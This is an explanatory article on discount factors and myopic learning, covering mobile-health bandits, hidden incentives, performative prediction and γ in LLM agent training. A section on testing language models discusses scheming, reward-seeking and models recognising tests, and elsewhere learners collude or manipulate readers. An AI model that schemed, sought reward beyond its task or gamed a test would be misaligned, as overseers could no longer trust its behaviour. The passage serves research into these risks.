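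| Actions affect the next state | High regret that keeps growing | Low regret | Lower than the bandit learner, and close to the MDP learner |

The MDP learner has higher regret in the bandit version because it uses data to estimate differences that don't exist. BHT-RL did worse than the pure MDP learner in some versions of the walking app where messages had a moderate effect. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the effect was hard to detect, which is consistent with the slow change in the table above.

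A designer can speed up the test by leaving out parts of the state that actions can't affect. In the walking app, for example, the algorithm didn't test whether messages change the weather or the time of day. The test assumes that the environment's rules stay the same, but people's responses to messages often change over time. It also requires either a manageable number of distinct states or a good model of how a continuous state changes.

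### Why HeartSteps charged for each suggestion

Testing doesn't settle which learner to use, because a designer may be fairly sure that actions affect later states and still have too little data to train an MDP learner. In *A Map of Bandits for E-commerce*, Liu and Li (2021) advise practitioners to ask first whether a bandit fits their problem, but add that one can be a good baseline even when long-term effects are significant.

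The second HeartSteps trial used a method between a pure bandit and a full MDP learner. The 90-day trial enrolled people with mildly raised blood pressure, and the reward was the logarithm of the step count in the 30 minutes after each decision. Liao and colleagues expected suggestions to increase walking immediately but to become a burden if they were too frequent, so a pure bandit would probably send too many. A full MDP learner would have needed far more data than one person provides in 90 days, especially since step counts are very noisy.

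They therefore kept a bandit-style learner and subtracted an estimated cost for later harm. The cost depends on a single number, the "dosage", which summarises how many suggestions the person has had recently:

new dosage = 0.95 · old dosage + 1 if the phone has sent a suggestion since the last decision

A suggestion's contribution to the dosage halves after about 13 or 14 decisions, or just under three days. The dosage also counts the app's separate reminders to stop sitting, since these can be a burden too.

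Each night, the algorithm solved a small MDP in which suggestions affect the future only through the dosage. The weather, the person's location and everything else varied independently of the agent's actions. This gave a future value for each dosage after sending a suggestion and after sending nothing, and the cost was the difference:

cost = γ · [future value after sending nothing − future value after sending]

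This is the left-hand side of the test for when a myopic choice is wrong, estimated with a very simple model. The phone was likely to send a suggestion if the immediate gain probably exceeded the cost. If the cost had been 0, the learner would have been an ordinary bandit. Liao and colleagues also kept the probability of sending between 10% and 80% so the trial would produce randomised data for later analysis.

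In simulations based on the first study, the algorithm earned more total reward than a standard Thompson sampling bandit for 29 of 37 people. This gain can't all be attributed to the cost, because the algorithm also used a more robust model of the immediate reward. Liao and colleagues tried values of γ from 0 to 0.95, and 0.9 performed best in all three rounds of tuning. At five decisions a day, a γ of 0.9 gives a horizon of only two days.

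In early real use, seven of the first eight participants took more steps after decision times than they had in their first week, when the phone sent no suggestions. The average increase was 125 steps per half-hour. There was no control group, and the participants had also started using the rest of the app, so this doesn't show that the algorithm caused the increase.

The records of two participants revealed problems. One participant had received many suggestions and began to respond less around 10 July, but the probability of sending didn't start to fall properly until 16 July. The penalty had lowered it, but too weakly and too late. The other participant showed no sign of benefiting from suggestions, yet the phone kept sending them with a probability of 20% to 40%. Liao and colleagues began revising the algorithm in response.

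Gazi and colleagues give a different account of the cost term in the second and third HeartSteps deployments, saying that it came from a single model of everyone in the first study. A fixed estimate is more stable than one that changes every night, but using one here means assuming that people with raised blood pressure tire of suggestions in the same way as the healthy adults in the first study.

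### Oralytics and the price of a message

Oralytics is a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. It decides twice a day whether to send a message, and an electric toothbrush measures the brushing that follows. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) say they chose a bandit because each person would face only 140 decisions and the brushing data were noisy. The algorithm also had to run unattended through a clinical trial, and the researchers couldn't redesign it once the trial began.

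The goal was brushing quality, measured as seconds of brushing minus seconds of pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. The learner's reward was this quality minus a charge for messages that were likely to be a burden. Trella and colleagues planned the following charges:

| Condition when the app sends a message | Charge |
|---|---|
| The person has recently brushed well and received messages more than about half the time | 100 |
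| The person has recently received messages more than about 80% of the time | 100 |

Both penalties can apply at once. "Recently" means a weighted average of the past 14 decisions, with newer ones counting more. If the app sends no messages for a week and then sends one at every decision, it crosses the first threshold after six messages and the second after ten. The average brushing session in the earlier studies lasted about 80 seconds, so a penalty of 100 outweighs the benefit most messages could have. In practice, the penalty works much like a cap on how often the app sends messages.

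The HeartSteps penalty came from data on people who had received suggestions. The Oralytics team had no comparable data, because neither of its two earlier datasets included any messages. One, described in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), covered 32 people for 28 days, and the other covered 13 people. Experts therefore set the thresholds, and the team chose the size of the penalties by simulation.

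In the simulations, people became less responsive when they received too many messages and could recover after a week with fewer. Trella and colleagues tried three strengths of this effect, and having no penalty on messages was the worst option each time. This is weaker support than it seems, because the simulated people lost interest at exactly the thresholds that triggered the penalty. The simulations show that a penalty helps if the experts are right about when messages become a burden, but don't test that assumption.

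Ten people tried a pilot version in spring 2023, according to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024). The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 79 people enrolled for 70 days each and that an engineering fault spoiled seven participants' data. The learner updated one shared model every Sunday, using everyone's data. Each morning it also produced a schedule of messages for the next 70 days, so a phone that missed an update could keep using the old schedule.

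The trial showed that a bandit with a penalty for delayed effects can run in a real clinical setting for months. But all participants had the same algorithm, so there was no comparison group without the penalty. The team planned to follow it with a randomised controlled trial starting in spring 2025.

### When an estimated cost goes wrong

A bandit with a penalty term accounts for delayed harm only as well as the penalty estimates it, and the estimate can miss harm that builds up slowly. The HeartSteps dosage mostly reflects the past week, and the Oralytics penalty ignores anything older than a week. Neither would account for a person who tolerates messages for two months and then deletes the app. The HeartSteps simulations couldn't reveal such an effect either, because they extended 42 days of data to 90 by repeating randomly chosen days, so they contained nothing that happens only in the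 third month.

Both systems base the penalty for sending messages mainly on the number sent, which can be misleading because one message during a meeting may annoy someone more than five at good moments. HeartSteps V2 added a measure of how much people used the app, which might reflect some of this annoyance. The first study hadn't collected this measure, so the designers had no data on how it related to people's responses and gave it a neutral starting value.

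When the pilot data contain no messages, designers have to assume even the direction of the messages' delayed effect. The Oralytics penalty for sending a message can never be negative, so it allows for messages that become a burden but not for messages that help someone form a habit. If a month of reminders leads to years of better brushing, the penalty makes the learner send too few reminders.

If the cost assigned to an action is wrong, it is easier to correct when the system keeps some randomness in its actions. Gazi and colleagues recommend deploying in cycles, in which designers run a learner, analyse its data and redesign it for the next group. HeartSteps has gone through four such deployments. The limits on its probability of sending a suggestion likely reduced participants' reward somewhat, but they let researchers estimate the effects of suggestions, including delayed ones, and use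 the results to revise the next version.

The analysis is harder when a learner pools people's data, as Oralytics does. One person's response changes the shared model, which affects the messages everyone else receives. Gazi and colleagues warn that standard statistical methods are generally invalid here because they treat people as independent. Methods that account for the dependence exist only for some kinds of learner.

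For the fifth HeartSteps deployment, the researchers are drawing causal diagrams of how a suggestion might affect later activity, for example by changing how much someone uses the app. The diagrams help them decide what to measure and which early signs could substitute for an outcome that takes months to appear. Gazi and colleagues know of no deployed system that has used such a diagram to learn faster. A diagram that omits a real delayed effect would also lead to the same mistake as a cost term that ignores it.

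## Why a discount factor of zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour

A designer may set γ to 0 even when there is plenty of data, because some ways of raising later rewards are unwelcome. Suppose a news site scores its recommender on how accurately it predicts readers' clicks. The recommender can raise its score by learning what readers like, but its score also rises if readers with unusual tastes leave, because the remaining readers are easier to predict. With γ at 0, training gives the recommender no credit for driving readers away, since the gain in accuracy comes later. The recommender may still learn to drive them away, depending on the rest of the training procedure.

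### Incentives that a learning algorithm ignores

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes. Snowy roads shift the inputs of a crash predictor trained on summer data, but the predictor didn't cause the snow. If a collision alarm helps drivers brake in time, crashes become rarer, which is a welcome shift that the alarm has caused. A system can also change its inputs without further training. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes language models whose outputs alter web pages and people's behaviour, which then affect the models' later outputs.

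Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that a learner responds to:

| Incentive | Meaning | Example at the news site |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The behaviour wouldn't improve performance | All readers are equally easy to predict, so driving some away gains nothing |
| Hidden | The behaviour would improve performance, but the learner wouldn't learn it more often than chance, even with unlimited training | The recommender learns from one click at a time |
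| Revealed | The learner would learn the behaviour, given enough capacity and training | The site keeps whichever recommender was most accurate over the past month |
| Pursued | The learner actually does it | The recommender that the site keeps drives readers away |

A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the behaviour is hard to learn. Good behaviour from a weak learner is therefore poor evidence that the incentive is hidden, and a stronger learner with the same training might pursue it.

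Hiding an incentive doesn't prohibit the behaviour either. A recommender with no incentive to change readers' opinions may still change them by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping opinions fixed, because people should be free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a past self

To find out which learning algorithms hide such incentives, Krueger and colleagues built a very small test. On each step, an agent either cooperates or defects. Its reward depends on that choice and on its choice one step earlier, as in a prisoner's dilemma where the other player is the agent's past self:

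| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the previous step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the previous step | 1/2 | 0 |

In both rows, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating. But cooperating moves the agent to the bottom row on the next step, which adds 1 to its next reward whatever it does then. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if γ > 1/2. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, and always defecting earns −1/2.

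The designer sets γ to 0 and wants the agent to defect, so an agent that cooperates fails the test. Cooperation here stands for any sacrifice of present reward that improves later conditions, such as showing readers articles that will drive some of them away. The test is simple enough that a learner should pursue the incentive to cooperate if its algorithm reveals it.

The basic learner uses REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, which makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it. The agent can't observe its previous action, and its policy is a single number, the probability of defecting. With γ = 0, the algorithm credits each action only with the reward on the same step. The agent draws each action independently, so the chance that it cooperated on the previous step is the same whether it now cooperates or defects. The bonus of 1 for past cooperation is therefore the same on average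 for both actions, and they differ only by the penalty of 1/2 for cooperating now. As intended, these learners almost always ended up defecting.

### Selection among whole learners

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Engineers use it mainly to find good settings, but it also copies the learners' policies. Population-based training is an outer loop, like the live experiments that Twitter's engineers used to choose notification thresholds.

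Every learner in the population still had γ = 0, and its score was its reward on the last step of the interval. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated. Selection happens more often when intervals are shorter, and larger populations are more likely to include unusually cooperative learners available to be copied.

A learner that cooperates with probability c on every step earns an average reward of (c − 1)/2. More cooperative learners therefore tend to score higher, and the outer loop copies them. Each learner's γ has no effect on this comparison.

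Krueger and colleagues propose two causes. The outer loop may select over a span long enough for cooperation to increase reward. It may also respond to a correlation between a learner's current policy and its current state. A learner that cooperates now was probably cooperating already, which puts it in the better row of the table.

The length of the span can't be the whole explanation, because cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues show how this could happen with an example of five agents that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. They work through the first two steps, and the rest of this table follows from the same rules if we break ties arbitrarily.

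| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Replacement after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 stays a defector |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 stays a cooperator |
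| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a cooperator |

A defector scores well for one step and badly after that, so defection spreads to one other agent and then dies out. This outcome depends on the starting mix, because in a population of defectors, a lone cooperator would earn −1 on its first step and selection would remove it at once. This may be another reason small populations cooperated less.

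Krueger and colleagues also tested each cause separately. They first replaced population-based training with an outer loop that uses REINFORCE to maximise total reward over the last T steps. The agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1, so selecting over a longer span is enough by itself to produce cooperation. They then isolated the correlation by using Q-learning with no outer loop.

The same problem can arise in supervised learning, which has no discount factor. In another test by the same researchers, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average 0, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying on the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and then removes the other prediction's random error. Ordinary training produced the intended predictions,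 but large populations of models trained with an outer loop often learned to give up present accuracy for later accuracy.

### How correlation makes cooperation look better

The Q-learner has γ = 0, so its Q-value for each action is the average reward it has received on the steps when it took that action. It picks the action with the higher Q-value 90% of the time and a random action otherwise.

Suppose that in the agent's data, each action matches the previous one a fraction m of the time. When the agent cooperates, it earns 0 after a match and −1 otherwise. When it defects, it earns −1/2 after a match and 1/2 otherwise. The averages are:

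Q(cooperate) = m · 0 + (1 − m) · (−1) = m − 1

Q(defect) = m · (−1/2) + (1 − m) · (1/2) = 1/2 − m

Cooperation has the higher Q-value when m − 1 > 1/2 − m, which means m > 3/4. If the agent chose its actions by tossing a coin, m would be 1/2 and defection would look better by 1/2. But a learner that repeats its preferred action for long stretches can have a much higher m. (If the two actions have different match rates, the average of the two rates has to exceed 3/4.)

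The agent doesn't cooperate permanently. While it is mostly cooperating, its occasional random defections usually follow cooperation and earn 1/2, which raises Q(defect). Once Q(defect) exceeds Q(cooperate), the agent switches to defecting. The first defection earns 1/2, but later ones mostly earn −1/2, so Q(defect) soon falls. Q(cooperate) changes little during this time because the agent rarely cooperates. When Q(defect) drops below Q(cooperate), the agent goes back to cooperating.

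In three of the five runs in Krueger and colleagues' main results, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. In runs like these, both Q-values stayed near −0.07. An agent that cooperates on a fraction c of steps earns an average reward of (c − 1)/2, so these values imply cooperation on about 86% of steps. They also imply that 93% of cooperative actions followed cooperation and 57% of defections followed defection. The two actions have equal Q-values when these rates average 75%, as they do here.

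This failure depends on the starting conditions. Across 30 runs, 10 agents mostly cooperated, but only because Krueger and colleagues had given each agent an artificial memory of earning −1/2 for defecting and set the starting state to "cooperated". Without this kind of start, the agent always learned to defect. The cooperation persisted when they extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, although they haven't proved that it lasts forever.

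The Q-learner makes the same mistake as the designer who compared app use after messages sent on busy and free days. The hidden cause here is the agent's previous action, which affects the reward and is correlated with the current action. If the agent could observe its previous action, it could keep separate Q-values for the two rows of the table, and defection would be better in both rows.

### Two learners that cooperate without planning to

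A similar correlation can arise between two separate learners. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies two Q-learners that each start every round with $2. Each learner either keeps its money or puts it into a shared pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. Keeping the money pays more whatever the other learner does, but each learner gets 2g dollars if both contribute and only $2 if both keep their money.

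In simulations with 10% random exploration, the learners mostly kept their money when g was low. When g was high, they contributed much of the time, with occasional spells of keeping. They couldn't have been rewarding or punishing each other, because neither remembered past rounds. When one learner began to keep its money, the other soon did the same, so both learned to expect a poor reward from keeping. They rarely tried contributing during these spells, so their estimates of its value stayed close to what they had earned when both contributed. They returned to contributing because those estimates were now higher than their estimates for keeping.

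The simulations used γ = 0.9, but far-sightedness doesn't explain the cooperation. Because these learners don't distinguish between states, the term γ · max Q is the same for both actions. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that, when both learners start with the same estimates, cooperation can persist only if the exploration rate is below

1 − √[(2 − g)/g]

This limit is 18% for g = 1.2 and 67% for g = 1.8, and it doesn't depend on γ. The proof uses a continuous-time approximation. Even below the limit, some starting estimates lead both learners to keep their money.

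The cooperation disappears if the algorithm updates its estimates for both actions at the same speed, because the estimate for the rarely tried action then stays up to date. When sellers use such algorithms to set prices, the algorithms can settle on high prices even though nobody agreed to this and neither algorithm plans ahead. The sellers could prevent this by changing the learning rule.

### A simulated news site

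Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. On each step one reader arrives, and more loyal types arrive more often. The recommender chooses which type of article to put at the top, and the reader clicks on an article. That type of reader then becomes more interested in the type of article at the top, and its loyalty changes according to how much the top article interested it.

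Krueger and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict each click, with no reward for later clicks. In the version with an outer loop, 20 recommenders ran in parallel, and every ten steps copies of the most accurate ones replaced the least accurate. The researchers ran 20 trials of this version and compared them with trials that used the same random seeds but no selection.

Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of readers change faster, and readers' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader typically made up almost the whole audience.

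Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same accuracy, because some of the extra change in readers might come with better predictions. Selection led to more change than ordinary training did above 60% accuracy, but less below it. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong learners could take advantage of the incentive. Accuracy tends to rise during a run, so this comparison may partly reflect differences between early and late training.

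The readers in this simulation change because the designers programmed them to, so we can't use it to learn how easily real readers change. It does show that an outer loop can make readers change more without changing what each recommender learns from. This result held across different settings only when the reader types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

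### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again with a method called context swapping, which runs several learners in several copies of the environment and moves each learner to the next copy after every step. If a learner cooperates, a different learner arrives in the improved environment and benefits, so cooperation no longer gives a learner an advantage over its competitors. This only works if there are more copies than steps between selections and the copies do not affect one another.

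In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In all the runs, swapping also stopped the Q-learners from mostly cooperating, because an agent's current state no longer depended on its own previous action.

In the news simulation, swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift when there was an outer loop, and it mainly made learning harder when there wasn't. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable for this simulation because the audiences grow apart, so the best recommendations for one audience may be wrong for the next. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the copies always have the same rewards and the same two possible states. A real recommender's audiences would probably be more like those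 in the news simulation.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Even when an incentive stays hidden, a learner can change its environment and then learn from the result. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions affect the outcomes they predict. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, the higher rate makes default more likely. Organisations often respond to changing data by repeatedly retraining the model on the latest data.

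Suppose that a bank has a riskier and a safer group of borrowers. The model predicts default rates of 50% + θ for the riskier group and 50% − θ for the safer one. The actual rates are 50% plus or minus (μ + εθ), where μ is the difference that would exist anyway and ε measures how strongly predictions affect borrowers. (This is Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin, retold with borrowers.) Each time the bank retrains the model, it sets θ to the difference it saw in the latest data:

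new θ = μ + ε · old θ

Retraining stops changing the model when θ = μ/(1 − ε). Perdomo and colleagues call this model performatively stable because it has the lowest error of any model on the data that its own use produces. The performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest error when we judge each model on the data that its own use would produce. Here it has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The next table uses μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3.

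| Model | Predicted default rate, riskier group | Actual rate, riskier group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The stable model's predictions are correct on average, but using it has raised the riskier group's default rate from 60% to 64.3%, although its training did not reward this increase. The optimal model overstates the risk because doing so pushes default rates further from 50%, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict and so lowers the error. This model is the worst of the three for riskier borrowers, so the bank has a good reason to hide this incentive. In other problems, ignoring the effect of one's actions is the costly mistake. In the goodwill example, the myopic advertiser settled at a stable point that earned less than the best steady level.

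The size of γ doesn't determine which of these models a learner finds. In the bank example, the prediction affects the borrower before the bank observes the outcome, so the whole effect falls within one step. Retraining treats the latest data as fixed and finds the stable model. But a learner with γ = 0 would find the optimal model if it tried different values of θ and kept the one with the lowest observed error. *IID vs Myopia* makes the general point that a learner concerned only with its next reward can still choose predictions because they make themselves come true.

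### Where retraining ends up

Retraining doesn't always converge. Suppose a traffic app predicts the chance of a jam on a road. If the prediction is 50% or more, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. Otherwise, it jams. Retraining sets the prediction to 0% after a clear day and 100% after a jam, so the app is wrong every time. A constant prediction of 50% would have a squared error of 0.25 instead of 1.

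Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if small changes to the model cause small enough changes in the data and the loss function (the measure of error) has enough curvature. They also show that any stable model lies within 2Lε/c of any optimal one, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change, ε is how sensitive the data are to the model, and c is the minimum curvature of the loss. A stable model is therefore close to an optimal one when the model has little influence on the data.

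With stronger influence, retraining can converge to the worst possible model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves this with an example in which the stable point becomes the worst one once the influence exceeds half the level at which retraining stops converging. A variation on the goodwill problem has the same structure. Suppose that advertising makes an audience more receptive instead of less:

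reward = s·x − x²/2

next s = 0.8x

Advertising, x, can now range only from 0 to 1. A myopic company again sets it equal to the audience's receptiveness, s, so advertising falls from 1 to 0.8, then 0.64, and so on towards 0. Any steady level x would earn 0.3x² per period, so 0 is the least profitable level. The bound on the distance is 1.6, which is uninformative here because two levels of advertising can differ by at most 1.

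Despite this risk, researchers often aim for stability. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that the organisation deploying a model usually wants the optimal one, but a stable one is easier to find and check. If retraining no longer changes the model, the designer knows that it fits its present data. To find out whether another model would have produced better outcomes, the designer has to try one and let people respond.

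Perdomo and colleagues assume that the data depend only on the current model, so people respond the same way each time the bank deploys it. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) later let the response also depend on the population's current state, for instance because some groups take longer than others to learn how to satisfy a new classifier. They give conditions under which retraining still converges, to a point near an optimal classifier. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021) models people with memory, whose state follows a Markov chain that the learner influences.

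*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend on every model deployed so far, as when a music platform's recommendations shape what its listeners later play. Because the data may never settle, the paper defines stability for a whole sequence of models. A sequence is stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that the sequence produced. This comparison leaves out how the fixed model would have changed the listeners' tastes.

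### Testing language models

The prisoner's dilemma test is for learning algorithms, and an already trained large language model raises a further problem. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, because a model trained on immediate rewards may still consider later ones when it chooses. The post describes a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 now but reduces its reward in the next episode by 10. An agent might reason that its earlier self thinks in the same way, so if it presses the button, its earlier self probably pressed too and it has just lost 10. It would then refuse to press, even if it cared only about the present episode. The agent relies on the same correlation as the Q-learner, but finds it by reasoning instead of by averaging past rewards.

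The argument is theoretical, and ordinary training may discourage such reasoning. One commenter on the post expects policy-gradient training to teach agents to defect in situations like this, and cooperation to be more likely if designers select among whole policies. That fits the results of Krueger and colleagues.

A model that plans ahead does not necessarily value future outcomes. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that a model may need to work out several future moves in a chess game just to predict the next one.

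In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith calls the span of time that training directly pressures a model to care about the "incentivized episode". With an outer loop, this span can be longer than γ suggests. Carlsmith also asks whether a model might develop goals that extend beyond the episode. In February 2026, Redwood Research published an argument that reward-seeking models may respond to distant incentives, such as a promise of reward from someone other than their developers, even though local rewards shaped them.

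*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a follow-up to the 2020 test by one of its authors, proposes testing language models with the prisoner's dilemma but reports no results. One option is to describe the game in a prompt, but the answers might depend heavily on the wording. The author thinks it is more straightforward to fine-tune the model on the game with γ = 0 and see whether it still cooperates.

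Cooperation would be hard to interpret even then, because the model might be imitating far-sighted people in its training data. It might also recognise the test, since the original paper is probably in that data. A commenter suggested using an invented language so that the model has less to imitate.

Another way to find out whether a model is pursuing reward is to give it contrasting beliefs, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) do in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Researchers could do something similar in the prisoner's dilemma by training one copy of a model to believe that cooperating increases reward on the next step and another to believe that it doesn't. If only the first copy cooperated, imitation would be a less likely explanation.

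## The discount factor in language-model agents that act over many turns

A language-model agent may take dozens of turns on a single task. It searches files, runs programs and edits code, and it often gets a reward only when a checker inspects the final result. Its actions change what it encounters later, so it needs a long horizon. The discount factor γ applies once per step, so the horizon that a given γ produces depends on what the designer chooses to count as a step.

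### Tokens, turns and whole attempts

Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual decision process, in which the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text with the token added.

A designer can also treat a whole response as one action. If the model only has to answer a maths question, the task is then a contextual bandit, as Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) point out in *GEM*, which introduces training environments for language-model agents. The answer earns a reward but does not affect the next question, so γ makes no difference.

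Giving a language model tools turns its task from a bandit problem into an MDP, because its actions can change the state that later turns start from. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an earlier wake-up alarm and all other alarms switched off. The agent reads the list of alarms, changes the time, switches off the gym alarm and then switches off the work alarm. Reading the list changes only what the agent knows, but the next three turns change the phone. Editing a file likewise changes what every later turn has to work with. Some actions are also irreversible. In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent that pushes a box into the wrong corner can't get it out.

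In a turn-level decision process, each action is a complete response and the state is the whole history before it. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that this is closer to how agents work, since the environment responds only to complete turns. They examined 2,048 attempts by a search agent trained with a critic, a network that estimates the return from each point in the text. In the typical attempt, differences between turns accounted for about 90% of the variation in those estimates.

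With γ at 1, the token-level and turn-level descriptions give every attempt the same return. With a lower γ they don't. If the only reward R arrives at the last step, T, the return credited to step t is

Gₜ = γ^(T−t) · R

The table shows how much of the final reward reaches the first step.

| γ | First of 10 turns | First of 40 turns | First of 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
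| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.007 |
| 0.9999 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

A discount factor that is mild when applied per turn can remove nearly all the credit for early tokens when applied per token. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared token-level and turn-level versions of PPO. They report that the token-level version needs γ = 1 because even a tiny reduction makes training diverge. They could vary γ in the turn-level version, and 0.99 worked well in a simulated online shop where the agent had about ten actions to find and buy a product.

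### Why γ = 1 is the default

Nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1, according to Yang and colleagues, and researchers rarely try other values. Each attempt usually receives one reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every attempt has a maximum length, so the return stays finite without discounting.

A popular training method, GRPO, also has no natural place for a lower γ. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and gives each one a score:

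advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes everything the model wrote in an above-average attempt more likely, and everything in a below-average one less likely. This avoids training a critic, but it gives every turn in an attempt the same score. Liu and colleagues describe this as treating the whole interaction as a single action, which fixes γ at 1. Scoring each turn separately by the same method would require several new continuations from every turn, and their number would grow exponentially.

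A designer can still multiply the final reward by γ to the power of the attempt's length, because that leaves one number per attempt. But when every attempt in a group succeeds, dividing by the standard deviation makes the pressure towards brevity as strong at γ = 0.999 as at γ = 0.95. Suppose a group consists of two successful attempts, one of 8 turns and one of 16. Their rewards are 0.66 and 0.44 at γ = 0.95, and 0.992 and 0.984 at γ = 0.999. In both cases the short attempt gets an advantage of +1 and the long one −1. A γ close to 1 protects accuracy only in groups where some attempts fail, because the gap in reward between success and failure is then much larger than the gap between short and long successes.

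Methods that compute a separate return for each turn avoid this restriction. One is PPO, which uses a critic. Another is Liu and colleagues' version of REINFORCE, which computes the discounted return from every turn and normalises those returns across the whole batch.

### A game in which extra turns are wasted

Liu and colleagues used their method to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the model receives feedback on whether the hidden number is larger or smaller. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time. Lower values of γ made the model use fewer turns, bringing it close to the optimum.

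Discounting helps here because it gives faster strategies a higher return. A player who guesses 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually find the number, after 25.5 guesses on average. If the game allows 50 turns and gives a reward of 1 for a correct guess, this strategy and binary search both have a return of 1 at γ = 1, so training favors neither. At γ = 0.95, binary search has an expected return of about 0.82 and counting upwards about 0.37.

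(Liu and colleagues give the optimal number of turns as the base-2 logarithm of 50, about 5.6. If a correct guess ends the game, perfect binary search takes 4.9 turns on average and never more than 6.)

### Tasks in which extra turns do the work

Ma and colleagues found the opposite in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which agents carry out everyday requests. An agent succeeds at a task if its final result passes all of the task's automatic checks. Attempts are much longer than in a guessing game, with a limit of 50 turns.

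Their method, ProCredit, reruns the checks after every turn. An agent that changes the alarm time but forgets to switch off the work alarm fails the task, just like an agent that does nothing, but it has passed some of the checks. ProCredit rewards each turn for the change in the fraction of checks passed:

reward for turn t = 0.5 · (fraction passed after turn t − fraction passed before it)

A successful attempt also earns 1 at the end. Training combines a comparison between whole attempts, as in GRPO, with a separate return for each turn. Only the per-turn returns use the discount factor γ.

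The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs. It includes GiGPO, another method that assigns credit to individual turns. Ma and colleagues trained GiGPO with the same progress rewards.

| Model size (parameters) | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 | GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | GiGPO, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 64.7% |
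| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 75.3% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% | 57.0% | 74.4% |

Removing the discount from ProCredit raised completion by about 3 points for the smallest model and by about 10 and 13 points for the two larger ones. The 3-point gain is within the normal variation between runs, but the other two are large, and they are unlikely to be specific to ProCredit because GiGPO shows the same pattern. With γ at 0.95, the larger models trained with ProCredit completed no more tasks than the smallest one.

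Ma and colleagues blame what they call a length tax. If an agent adds a turn that leaves the environment unchanged, every later reward arrives one turn later, so earlier turns lose 5% of the credit they would have received from those rewards. The loss is the same whether or not the task requires the extra turn. In the alarm example, reading the list gets 5% less credit than the change of time that follows it, although the agent can't safely skip reading the list. At γ = 1, the two turns get equal credit.

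### When discounting shortens the wrong thing

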